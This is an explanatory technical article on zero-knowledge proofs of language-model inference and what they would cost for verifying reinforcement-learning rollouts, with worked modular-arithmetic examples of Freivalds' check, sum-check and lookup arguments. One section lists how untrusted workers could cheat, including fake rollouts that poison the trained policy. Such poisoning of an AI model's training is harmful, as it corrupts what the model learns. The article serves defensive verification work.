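# Zero-knowledge proofs of language model inference, and what they would cost for reinforcement-learning rollouts

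## What is a rollout, and why might a worker have to prove that it is genuine?

A zero-knowledge proof of language model inference is cryptographic evidence that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produced a particular output. The party that ran the model makes the proof, and others can check it without running the model or seeing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers have built these proofs mostly for the customers of hosted models, who receive only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what these customers cannot tell: which model wrote the text, whether the provider saved memory and time by storing the weights at lower precision than it advertises (quantisation), whether it cut the answer short, and whether it made its random choices with the randomness it had promised.

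Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, is a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model in training generates. Generating rollouts takes most of the computing, and some projects now give this work to machines that belong to strangers. The training goes wrong if some other model wrote the text that the strangers send back.

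### One pass round the loop

The policy is the model being trained, and its weights change at every training step. The trainer is the party that collects rollouts, updates the weights and sends out the new policy. An inference worker is a machine that receives the policy and generates rollouts with it.

A step begins when the workers have a copy of the policy and a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. At each position in a rollout, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The worker draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A program then gives the rollout a reward. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a small deduction for missing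 a requested length. On coding tasks, an answer that passed only some of the tests also earned 0, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorise the public tests.

The trainer now turns rewards into an update. INTELLECT-2 used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts for the same task with one another. If rollout i earned the reward rᵢ, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

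Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

If four of sixteen rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, then μ = 0.25 and σ ≈ 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore kept requesting rollouts until they had a full batch with non-zero advantages, which increased the amount of generation per step.

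GRPO assumes that the trainer knows which policy generated the tokens. For each token, it divides the probability under the policy being updated by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout, which corrects for small differences between the two. If a worker samples from some other distribution, this correction is wrong. According to *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), the gradient then contains a term that amounts to supervised fine-tuning toward the worker's distribution, so the policy partly learns to imitate whatever the worker was running.

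### Why strangers can do the generating

GPUs that update a large model together exchange a lot of data at every step, so trainers put them in one cluster with fast internal links. Generation doesn't need such links, because each worker takes the weights and a prompt, works independently of the others, and returns text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) gives this low traffic as the reason GRPO suits scattered machines.

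Scattered machines may still belong to companies that the trainer has reason to trust. *AuroraRL* (2026), for instance, keeps the trainer on one well-provisioned cluster and spreads generation over several cloud providers and regions. INTELLECT-2, by contrast, was permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a consumer-grade GPU could be enough. A trusted cluster updated the weights, and relay servers passed each new version to the workers, a 62 GB transfer that took 14 minutes on average. Each worker checked a central counter to find which training step still lacked rollouts, then generated some for that step and uploaded them, so machines could come and go without disturbing the run. For coding tasks, the workers also ran the programs the model wrote. Trusted validators checked the uploads before the trainer used them, and a worker whose file failed lost its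 place in the pool.

The trainer keeps training during the 14-minute transfer, so workers generate rollouts with weights that are two or more steps old. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose in the same way with a lag of up to four steps as with no lag. AuroraRL keeps the lag to one step, and *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that some training objectives, such as distillation (teaching one model to imitate another), tolerate little lag. A genuine rollout is therefore one generated by an agreed version of the policy, which need not be the newest.

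### How a worker might cheat

When a network pays for rollouts, a worker gains by using less compute on each one. The simplest way to do this is to run a smaller model. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, say commercial providers have the same incentive. Running a heavily quantised copy of the right model also saves money and is harder to notice, because most of its tokens will match the original's. A worker might also keep using old weights to avoid a 62 GB download. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a decentralised platform, grail, whose validators look for rollouts from outdated or modified checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). Because long rollouts take more compute than short ones, a worker might end them early. Jaghouar and colleagues guarded against this, and against workers who pick easy tasks or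 tasks they have completed before.

A worker can fake a rollout without running a model, either by copying one of the worked solutions that come with many mathematics datasets or by having a person write a solution by hand. Blagoev and colleagues showed that invented completions can earn full reward and still teach the policy unwanted behaviour, so a worker might also fake rollouts to sabotage training, even if doing so saved no money.

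Biased sampling is harder to detect. A worker could run the right weights, generate far more rollouts than the trainer asked for, and submit only a selection. The policy could have produced every token in the selection, so a check of the weights alone would find no fault, but the group is no longer a random sample. If the worker in the earlier example discards failures until twelve of the sixteen rollouts it submits are correct, the advantage of a correct rollout falls from 1.73 to 0.58, and the policy learns less from a problem it usually fails to solve. A worker that computes rewards on its own machine can also report a false score for a genuine rollout.

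### What a proof system guarantees

A prover produces a proof about a computation, and a verifier checks the proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual claim for a language model. The public statement consists of the model's architecture, the input, the output, and a commitment to the weights. The private witness consists of the weights and any intermediate values that the proof needs. The verifier should accept exactly when there are weights that match the commitment and make this architecture produce this output from this input. This statement doesn't cover how the worker chose its random tokens. Solberg's statement adds this by requiring the output to equal F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the prover did not choose.

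A commitment is a short value that fixes a large body of data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. A common way to make one is with a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function to turn any input into a short, practically unique string. The prover hashes each block of data, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one string remains. Changing a single model weight in the data changes that final string. The prover can also open a commitment by revealing values at chosen positions and proving that they match the committed data (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). INTELLECT-2 used a simpler, related method in which the trainer published a hash of every checkpoint and workers compared it with the hash of what they had downloaded.

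Four properties matter in what follows. Completeness means an honest prover's proof always passes. Soundness means a false statement passes only with negligible probability; for the interactive form of Solberg's proof, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. Succinctness means the proof is quick to check and far smaller than the computation. For example, the proofs in *zkLLM* (2024) are under 200 kB for a 13-billion-parameter model, whose weights would fill 26 GB at 16 bits each. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the witness must be able to simulate everything the verifier sees.

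Many proof systems are first designed as interactive protocols, in which the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover must answer it. Cheating is hard because the prover has to fix its values before it learns where the verifier will test them. But this exchange is inconvenient when thousands of workers upload files at different times, and it convinces only the verifier who took part. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The verifier later recomputes the hashes to check the challenges. If the prover alters an earlier message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too.

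A dishonest prover can now retry in private as often as it likes, so the soundness error must be tiny. With an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, a prover that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes in search of a lucky challenge would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion. A proof with all these features is called a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must have the witness.

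### Prefill and decode

A language model processes tokens in two ways, called decode and prefill, and decode is much slower. In decode, the model generates tokens one at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the whole model because it depends on the one before. In prefill, the tokens already exist, as in a prompt, so the model can process them all in one parallel pass. Both take about the same arithmetic per token, and decode is slower mainly because it moves more data between a GPU's memory and its processors. To decode a single rollout of 1,000 tokens with INTELLECT-2's 62 GB of weights, a worker reads the weights a thousand times, or 62 terabytes in all, whereas prefill over the same tokens can read them once. Workers reduce this traffic by decoding many rollouts at once, so that each read serves all of them, but decode is usually still much slower.

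A validator can also use prefill to check a rollout directly. At every position, prefill computes the probabilities that the policy gives to the next token, and an honest worker will have sampled from these same probabilities, up to rounding. Running the same model over the finished tokens again is called recomputation. INTELLECT-2's validators used it, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that it took far less time than generation. Their trainer ran the rollouts through the model again anyway, with its own current weights, because GRPO needs token probabilities and those from the workers' software were not numerically stable.

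Proving overhead is the processor time needed to prove a set of tokens divided by the time needed to run the model on them. The same prover will have a much higher overhead when measured against fast prefill than against slow decoding, so an overhead figure means little without its baseline.

### Hidden weights and shared weights

Work on zkML, the use of zero-knowledge proofs to show that a machine-learning model ran correctly, usually assumes that the provider wants to keep its model's weights secret. *zkLLM* notes that companies often treat a model's parameters as intellectual property. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. FlashProve, the prototype Anthropic released with that post, reveals nothing about the weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s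 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that this matters to companies that keep their weights private. The customer has no easy alternative to a proof, because most clients could not feasibly rerun a large model locally even if they had the weights (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026).

With rollouts, by contrast, there is usually nothing to hide. The trainer made the policy and sent it to the worker, so both have the weights, and both see the prompt and the tokens. Rollout verification can therefore avoid the limits that secrecy imposes. According to Solberg, FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the provider must replace it, while the commitment in *Sable* is an ordinary Merkle root that anyone with the weights can recompute and that serves any number of proofs. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge,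 and Solberg estimates that its proofs would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 uses, but this is not a risk when the worker and trainer already share the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also makes no zero-knowledge claim for its prototype, though it still calls the field "zkML".

The trainer needs a proof to be sound and to take little compute to check. Unlike the customer, it can also recompute the rollout with one prefill on hardware it already owns. For the trainer's own purposes, a proof saves work only if checking it takes less compute than that prefill, and the worker must still spend compute making the proof.

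## How can checking a matrix multiplication cost less than doing it?

Most of the compute in a prefill goes into multiplying matrices. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, holds each token as a row of a few thousand numbers, and each of its layers multiplies these rows by several matrices of weights. For a product C = AB of two n × n matrices, every entry of C is a sum of n products,

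Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ,

and C has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. With n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion. The three matrices together contain only 50 million numbers, so a check that cost little more than reading them would be over a thousand times cheaper than the multiplication. Such checks exist, and they all rely on randomness.

### Why the arithmetic is modulo a prime

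Proof systems replace ordinary numbers with a finite field, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and reduce every result to its remainder after division by p. This arithmetic is exact, and the numbers stay below p however many multiplications a protocol performs. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals.

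The modulus must be prime so that a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. This limit does not hold for other moduli. Modulo 8, for example, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7). With a prime modulus, two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so they almost always differ at a random point. The soundness of every protocol in this section depends on this fact.

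*zkLLM* converts a model's numbers to field elements by scaling and rounding them. Suppose the scale is 64 and the prime p is 101. A weight of −0.047 becomes −3.008, which rounds to −3, and −3 modulo 101 is 98. Small positive integers represent themselves, and the integers just below p represent the negative ones.

The prime must be large enough that sums don't wrap around. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2¹⁴ in absolute value, so a sum of 4,096 of them is at most 2²⁶, and any prime above 2²⁷ can represent both positive and negative sums. This assumes that the entries of A and B are 8-bit integers, which a proof system has to enforce separately. In practice the prime is usually much larger, because the chance of missing an error shrinks as p grows. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ as the usual range for field sizes. Some systems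 use a small prime for speed and draw their random challenges from a larger field built on top of it.

Converting the model to integers can change its outputs slightly, and the proof covers only the integer version. Multiplying two scaled numbers also squares the scale, so the model must divide and round again before the next layer. Because rounding is neither addition nor multiplication, provers usually handle it with lookup arguments, which show that values appear in a fixed table.

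### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest check in 1977. The prover sends C. The verifier then picks a random r in the field, forms the vector x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), and accepts if

Cx = A(Bx).

The check computes Bx first and then multiplies the result by A, which takes only two matrix-vector products. Computing AB first would mean doing the full multiplication. Computing Cx takes a third matrix-vector product, so the total is 3n² multiplications, or about 50 million for n = 4,096.

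Suppose one row of C is wrong, and call the errors in its entries d₀, d₁, …, dₙ₋₁. The two sides then differ in that row by d₀ + d₁r + … + dₙ₋₁rⁿ⁻¹. This is a non-zero polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1, so at most n − 1 values of r make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For n = 4,096 and p near 2¹²⁸, this bound is below 2⁻¹¹⁶. Choosing every entry of x independently, as in Freivalds' original version, lowers the bound to 1/p.

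As an example modulo 101, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest prover sends 51 in place of 50. The verifier draws r = 10, so x = (1, 10). It computes Bx = (65, 87), and then A(Bx) = (239, 543), which is (37, 38) modulo 101. The prover's matrix gives (239, 553), or (37, 48). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. It would have missed this error only if it had drawn r = 0.

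As with any random challenge, the verifier must choose r after receiving C. It must also have all three matrices, a requirement that is hard to meet for a transformer, because a forward pass contains hundreds of multiplications and the result of one feeds the next. A trainer has the weights and the tokens but not the intermediate results. For a rollout of 1,000 tokens and a model 4,096 numbers wide, a typical intermediate matrix has about 4 million entries. At one byte per entry, three hundred of these matrices would take up 1.2 GB, while the text itself is a few kilobytes.

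### The sum-check protocol

If the prover and verifier interact, the prover doesn't need to send the intermediate matrices. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990 to verify very large sums, and *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) applied it to matrix products while adding very little computation for the prover.

The protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial. If n is a power of two, a row number is a string of log₂ n bits, and so is a column number, so a matrix is a function that takes 2 log₂ n bits and returns an entry. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable and agrees with this function on all bit strings. It is called the multilinear extension of the matrix, written Ã for a matrix A. For a 2 × 2 matrix it is

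Ã(x, y) = A₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + A₀₁(1 − x)y + A₁₀x(1 − y) + A₁₁xy.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, but the formula can also be evaluated at other points, such as x = 3 and y = 5. These extra values make errors easy to find. If a prover changes one entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the multilinear extension changes almost everywhere, so a verifier that evaluates it at one random point of the field will almost certainly notice, whereas inspecting one random entry of the matrix would almost certainly miss the change. The extensions of two different n × n matrices agree on at most a fraction (2 log₂ n)/p of all points, where p is the size of the field.

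The rule for multiplying matrices carries over to the extensions:

C̃(x, y) = Σ_b Ã(x, b) B̃(b, y),

where b runs over all n strings of log₂ n bits. The verifier picks a random row point u and a random column point v, each a list of log₂ n field elements. The claim that C = AB then shrinks to a claim about one number, c = C̃(u, v). Writing g(z) for Ã(u, z) B̃(z, v), the prover must now show that the n values g(b) add up to c.

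In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable of g open, calls it X, and sums over all the others. The result is a polynomial g₁(X) of degree 2, which the prover can send as three numbers. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c, since those two values should add up to the whole sum. It then picks a random field element s₁ and sends it to the prover. The remaining claim is that g, with its first variable fixed at s₁, sums to g₁(s₁), and this sum has half as many terms. The parties repeat this for each remaining variable in turn.

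After log₂ n rounds (12 for n = 4,096), every variable has a fixed value, and the prover's claim is now about the value of g at a single random point s = (s₁, s₂, …). The verifier evaluates Ã(u, s) and B̃(s, v), multiplies them, and accepts if the product matches the claimed value.

A prover that starts with a false sum can't send the correct g₁, because the correct g₁ would fail the test g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c. It has to send a different polynomial of degree 2, which agrees with the correct one at no more than two points. Unless s₁ is one of those points, the prover enters the next round with another false claim. The chance that it escapes this way in at least one round is at most (2 log₂ n)/p. A wrong C can also go undetected because of the random choice of u and v, with at most the same probability, so the total soundness error is at most (4 log₂ n)/p. For n = 4,096 and p near 2¹²⁸, this is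 48/2¹²⁸, or less than 2⁻¹²².

### The 2 × 2 example again

With the matrices from the Freivalds example, the extensions are

Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y,
B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y,
C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

The verifier picks u = 3 and v = 5. For the correct product, C̃(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 modulo 101. Because log₂ 2 = 1, there is only one round. An honest prover sends

g₁(X) = Ã(3, X) B̃(X, 5) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X².

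The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101, as claimed. It draws s = 10 and computes g₁(10) = 510, which is 5 modulo 101. Then it evaluates the two matrices itself, getting Ã(3, 10) = 17 and B̃(10, 5) = 30. Their product is 510, which is also 5 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 51 instead of 50. The last term of C̃ becomes 5xy, and the value at (3, 5) becomes 181, or 80 modulo 101. The honest polynomial's values at 0 and 1 sum to 65, so it would fail the first test. The prover instead sends 70 + 39X + 2X², which raises the sum by the missing 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 111, which sum to 181, or 80, so it passes the first test. But at s = 10 it gives 660, or 54, while the value computed from the matrices is still 5, so the verifier rejects. This polynomial matches the honest one only at s = 0. A different false polynomial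 could match it at two points at most, so the prover's chance of passing with this false sum is at most 2 in 101.

### What the check costs

The prover can produce its messages with work proportional to n². It first computes Ã(u, b) and B̃(b, v) for every bit string b, which takes one pass over each matrix and produces two lists of n numbers. After each challenge, it merges the entries of each list in pairs, halving the list's length, so all the rounds together add only work proportional to n. The proof doesn't depend on how the prover computed C, so the prover can use the fastest multiplication routine available.

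| Method | Extra work for the prover | Work for the verifier | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | none | n³ | none |
| Freivalds' check | none | O(n²) | n², for C |
| Sum-check, verifier holds A and B | O(n²) | O(n²) | O(log n), plus C if the verifier needs it |

*Lecture 5*, a set of slides from Georgetown University, gives timings for this protocol. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, proving the result took another 0.03 seconds, and checking took 0.09 seconds. At 2,048 × 2,048, the times were 18.23, 0.13 and 0.30 seconds, and the parties exchanged 288 bytes. Proving added 1.4% to the time for the smaller multiplication and 0.7% to the time for the larger one.

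These percentages don't apply to language models. The baseline was a naive multiplication routine, whereas a GPU has dedicated circuits for multiplying low-precision matrices. Each of the prover's n² operations acts on field elements that may be 256 bits long, and takes far longer than an 8-bit multiplication.

The savings also depend on the shape of the matrices, and the prover gains only when it proves many tokens together. When m tokens pass through a weight matrix with n rows and q columns, the multiplication takes mnq steps, and *zkLLM* gives the prover's work as O(mn + nq). For 1,000 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the multiplication takes about 17 billion steps and the proof about 21 million, roughly 800 times fewer. For a single token, both take about 17 million steps, and each step of the proof is slower than a step of the multiplication.

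### Chaining the layers

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier must still evaluate Ã and B̃. In a transformer, A is usually the output of an earlier layer, which the verifier does not have. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 with what is now called the GKR protocol, in which the verifier asks the prover for the value of Ã(u, s). The answer is a claim about the extension of one matrix at one random point. The protocol began with the same kind of claim, so the parties can run another sum-check to reduce this one to a claim about the layer before.

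The proof thus runs backwards through the model, from an evaluation of the output at a random point to an evaluation of the input, which the verifier can compute because it knows the tokens. The intermediate matrices stay on the prover's machine. *zkLLM* assembles its proofs in this order.

When one matrix feeds several operations, the verifier can end up with two claims about the values of the matrix's extension, each at a different point. In the method Thaler describes, the prover sends a polynomial that it claims gives the extension's values along the line through both points. The verifier checks the two claimed values against this polynomial, then picks a random point on the line and carries backwards only the claim about the extension's value there.

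In its general form, GKR works on an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. For a circuit with S gates in d layers, the parties exchange O(d log S) field elements, and the soundness error is O((d log S)/p). The prover's work is proportional to S. According to ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*, a modern prover is less than ten times slower than a C++ program for matrix multiplication. But a 4,096 × 4,096 product written as a circuit has 69 billion multiplication gates, and *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory needed to compile matrix-heavy networks into circuits as prohibitive. Provers built for language models therefore treat each matrix product as one step with its own sum-check, which avoids the n³ gates.

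A chain of separate sum-checks produces a proof that grows with the number of matrix operations. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this growth. It represents a network as a graph of matrix operations and reduces claims about the final output to claims about the inputs and weights. A second proof system then proves that the first proof passes its checks, so the verifier receives only the short second proof. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's time is O(Mn²), while proof size and checking time are O(log(Mn)). The system also hides the network's architecture, but this doesn't help a trainer and worker who both know it.

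### Polynomial commitments

When the chain reaches the input, each multiplication by a weight matrix W has left a claim about the value of W̃ at some random point, and these are the only claims that remain.

A trainer that holds the weights can compute these values itself in one pass over all the weights, with roughly one or two multiplications for each. That is comparable to the arithmetic of running the model on one or two tokens, though each operation is slower. Unlike recomputation, this takes no more work as the number of tokens in the proof grows.

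A verifier without the weights needs a polynomial commitment. The prover commits to W̃ in advance. The verifier later picks a point, and the prover returns the value of W̃ there with a short proof that it matches the commitment. A plain Merkle tree can't do this because it can prove only individual stored entries, and the value of W̃ at a random point depends on every weight. The prover can also use polynomial commitments for intermediate values that the verifier never sees.

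a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* divides the popular schemes into two broad classes, one built on elliptic curves and the other on hash functions. An elliptic curve supplies points that are easy to add together, but no known method lets an ordinary computer work out efficiently how many times someone added a point to itself. To commit to weights w₁, w₂, …, the prover takes fixed public points G₁, G₂, … and computes w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …, usually with a random term that hides the weights. Adding two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the data, so a verifier can merge many claims and check them together.

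A hash-based scheme first expands the data with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different lists differ in many positions. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the expanded list, and the verifier asks to see random positions in it. A prover that has committed to something other than a valid encoding will very probably fail at one of them.

Thaler compares the main schemes for a polynomial in one variable with N coefficients. In the table, λ is the security level in bits.

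| Scheme | Built on | Commitment | Proof of a value | Trusted setup | Quantum resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | elliptic curves | constant size | constant size | yes | no |
| Hyrax with Bulletproofs | elliptic curves | O(√N) curve points | O(log N) curve points | no | no |
| FRI | hashing | one hash | O(λ log² N) hashes | no | plausible |
| Ligero | hashing | one hash | O(λ√N) field elements | no | plausible |

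*zkLLM* uses Hyrax. For a matrix with N = 2²⁴ weights, the commitment contains √N = 4,096 points and takes about 131 kB if each point fills 32 bytes. Hash-based schemes have short commitments but long proofs. According to Thaler, a FRI proof at 100 bits of security is well over 100 kB when the code expands the data sixteenfold. Expanding the data twofold instead makes the prover about eight times faster and the proof about four times larger.

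Neither family is always faster. Ligero and a related scheme, Brakedown, have faster provers than FRI but even larger proofs. In 2023, Thaler judged that elliptic-curve schemes without a trusted setup take roughly as long as Ligero and Brakedown to commit to large polynomials. KZG can take longer because it needs a special type of curve on which operations may be slower. Newer schemes in both families commit to small integers much faster than to full-sized field elements, which suits quantised weights.

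Two of the usual objections to elliptic curves matter little for rollouts. KZG's trusted setup involves a secret number, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. If the trainer is the only verifier, it can run the setup itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else. Quantum computers could also forge elliptic-curve proofs, but a trainer checks each rollout soon after it arrives, so a quantum computer built years later can't affect the proofs it has already accepted.

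### The work that remains large

Once sum-check has made the multiplications easy to prove, most of the prover's remaining work is in the commitments. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) identifies two tasks that dominate a prover's work: committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. Sum-check reduces both because it forces the prover to compute correctly without requiring a commitment to every intermediate value. As commitment schemes improve, sum-check itself can become the largest part of the prover's work.

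The provider of a hosted model can reuse one commitment to the weights for many customers, but each proof of a value still requires work on all the weights involved. In reinforcement learning, the weights change at every training step, so a policy like INTELLECT-2's would need a new commitment to 32 billion numbers each time. The trainer could make each commitment once for all workers, or avoid the commitments by evaluating the weight polynomials itself.

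Commitments to intermediate values are harder to avoid. A chain of matrix products needs no commitments between its steps, but a transformer has non-linear functions between its multiplications, and a prover that uses lookup arguments for these functions generally commits to their inputs and outputs. Longer rollouts produce more values to commit to. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, uses many parallel units called heads. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a 1,000-token sequence produces up to a million scores per head in every layer. The worker has to make new commitments to such values for each rollout, even when the trainer already holds the weights.

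## How are softmax and other non-linear steps proved?

Between its matrix multiplications, a transformer applies functions that sums and products alone cannot express. Softmax turns each row of attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An activation function such as ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU acts on every entry of a large intermediate matrix. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU and SwiGLU are smoother alternatives. Normalisation divides each token's numbers by a measure of their spread, which requires a square root. A quantised model must also round after its multiplications.

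Softmax and other non-linear steps are a small part of ordinary inference but can be most of the work in a proof. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mystique, an earlier proof system for neural networks, took about 8 minutes to prove the non-linear functions in one run of ResNet-101, an image classifier. That was more than 80% of the total proving time.

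### Why a finite field makes them awkward

A finite field has its own division and square roots, but they don't give the values a model needs. Modulo 101, 1 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves remainder 1, but a model needs 0.5. Similarly, 45 is a square root of 5, because 45² = 2,025, which leaves remainder 5, but a model needs about 2.24. Comparison fails because a proof system stores −3 as 98, which is larger than 5 as an ordinary whole number. Rounding fails too. The system stores −8 as 93, and 93 divided by 4 rounds to 23, but the correct answer, −2, is stored as 99. Exponentials of whole numbers are usually not whole numbers, so they also need rounding.

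A low-degree polynomial also cannot compute these functions exactly. For example, dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 0 for every integer from 0 to 63. A polynomial that matches this step would have at least 64 roots without being zero everywhere, so its degree must be at least 64. Dividing by a scale of 2¹⁶ would require a degree of at least 65,536.

The direct solution is to work with bits. The prover supplies the bits b₀, b₁, b₂, … of a number x, and the verifier checks that

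bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) = 0 for every i, and b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … = x.

The first equation forces each bᵢ to be 0 or 1. Once it has the bits, a circuit can compare, round and divide as a computer chip does, but these operations need many gates. According to Hao and colleagues, one exponential, division or reciprocal square root takes between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates. In a 2,048-token sequence, each attention head has up to 4.2 million scores, so one head's exponentials could need more than 12 billion gates.

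Seven bits can represent any number up to 127, so modulo 101 the number 20 has two encodings, the bits of 20 and the bits of 121. A cheating prover could use the bits of 121 to change the result of a comparison. The verifier therefore also needs to check that the bits encode a number below the modulus p.

### Supplying the answer and checking it

A prover only has to show that a result is right, not how it computed it. To divide x by 4 and round down, it can supply a quotient q and a remainder r, and the verifier checks that x = 4q + r. For x = 11, the correct answer is q = 2 and r = 3. But q = 28 and r = 0 also satisfy the equation modulo 101, because 4 × 28 = 112 = 101 + 11. So the prover must also show that r is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and that q lies in the small range that the model's numbers can take.

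Qu and colleagues use this method for GPT-2, an early language model, and reduce each division or square root to a range check. They prove all of GPT-2's normalisation layers in under 30 seconds, compared with over 4,000 seconds using the method of Hao and colleagues. The remaining problem is to check millions of ranges efficiently.

### A small lookup, worked through

A lookup argument proves that every value in a list appears in a fixed public table. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, the argument is a range check for remainders after division by 4. If the table contains pairs of inputs and outputs, the argument can prove that the outputs of any function are correct on a limited set of inputs.

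Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, gave the method now known as logUp. Let the list be s₁, …, s_D and the table t₁, …, t_N. Every value in the list appears in the table exactly when there are numbers m₁, …, m_N such that

Σᵢ 1/(X + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X + tⱼ)

for the variable X. An honest prover sets mⱼ to the number of times tⱼ occurs in the list.

Suppose the list is 1, 3, 1, 1. The prover commits to the list and to the counts 0, 3, 0, 1. The verifier then picks a random value for X, say 5, and both sides become sums of ordinary field elements. Modulo 101, 1/6 is 17 and 1/8 is 38, so the left side is 17 + 38 + 17 + 17 = 89. The right side is:

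| Table entry t | Count m | 1/(5 + t) | m/(5 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 51 |
| 2 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Sum | | | 89 |

Suppose a dishonest prover's list is 1, 4, 1, 1. The term 1/(X + 4) has a zero denominator at X = −4, and no term on the right does, so no choice of counts can make the two sides equal as functions. At X = 5, the left side is 96, and the right side, with the counts in the table, is still 89. A prover that knew X in advance could change the first count from 0 to 35, which would raise the right side to 96, so the prover must commit to the counts before the verifier picks X. A false list then passes for at most D + N − 1 values of X, a negligible fraction of a large field.

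The identity also requires p to be larger than the number of values in the list. Otherwise, a prover working modulo 101 could include the forbidden value 4 101 times, and those fractions would sum to zero. A system with a 31-bit prime can therefore put at most about two billion values into one lookup.

To prove that y = f(x), the prover looks up x + αy, where α is another random number picked by the verifier, in a table of the function's input-output pairs combined the same way. For example, a table for 50·exp(−x), rounded to whole numbers, could hold the pairs (0, 50), (1, 18), (2, 7) and (3, 2). With α = 10, these become 96, 80, 72 and 23 modulo 101. The correct pair (1, 18) gives 80, which is in the table, while the false pair (1, 19) gives 90, which is not.

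### What a lookup costs the prover

To fit the fractions into sum-check, the prover supplies them as values. For a challenge β, it computes Aᵢ = 1/(β + sᵢ) for each list entry sᵢ and Bⱼ = 1/(β + tⱼ) for each table entry tⱼ. It then proves three equations that contain only additions and multiplications: Aᵢ(β + sᵢ) = 1 for every i, Bⱼ(β + tⱼ) = 1 for every j, and Σᵢ Aᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼBⱼ.

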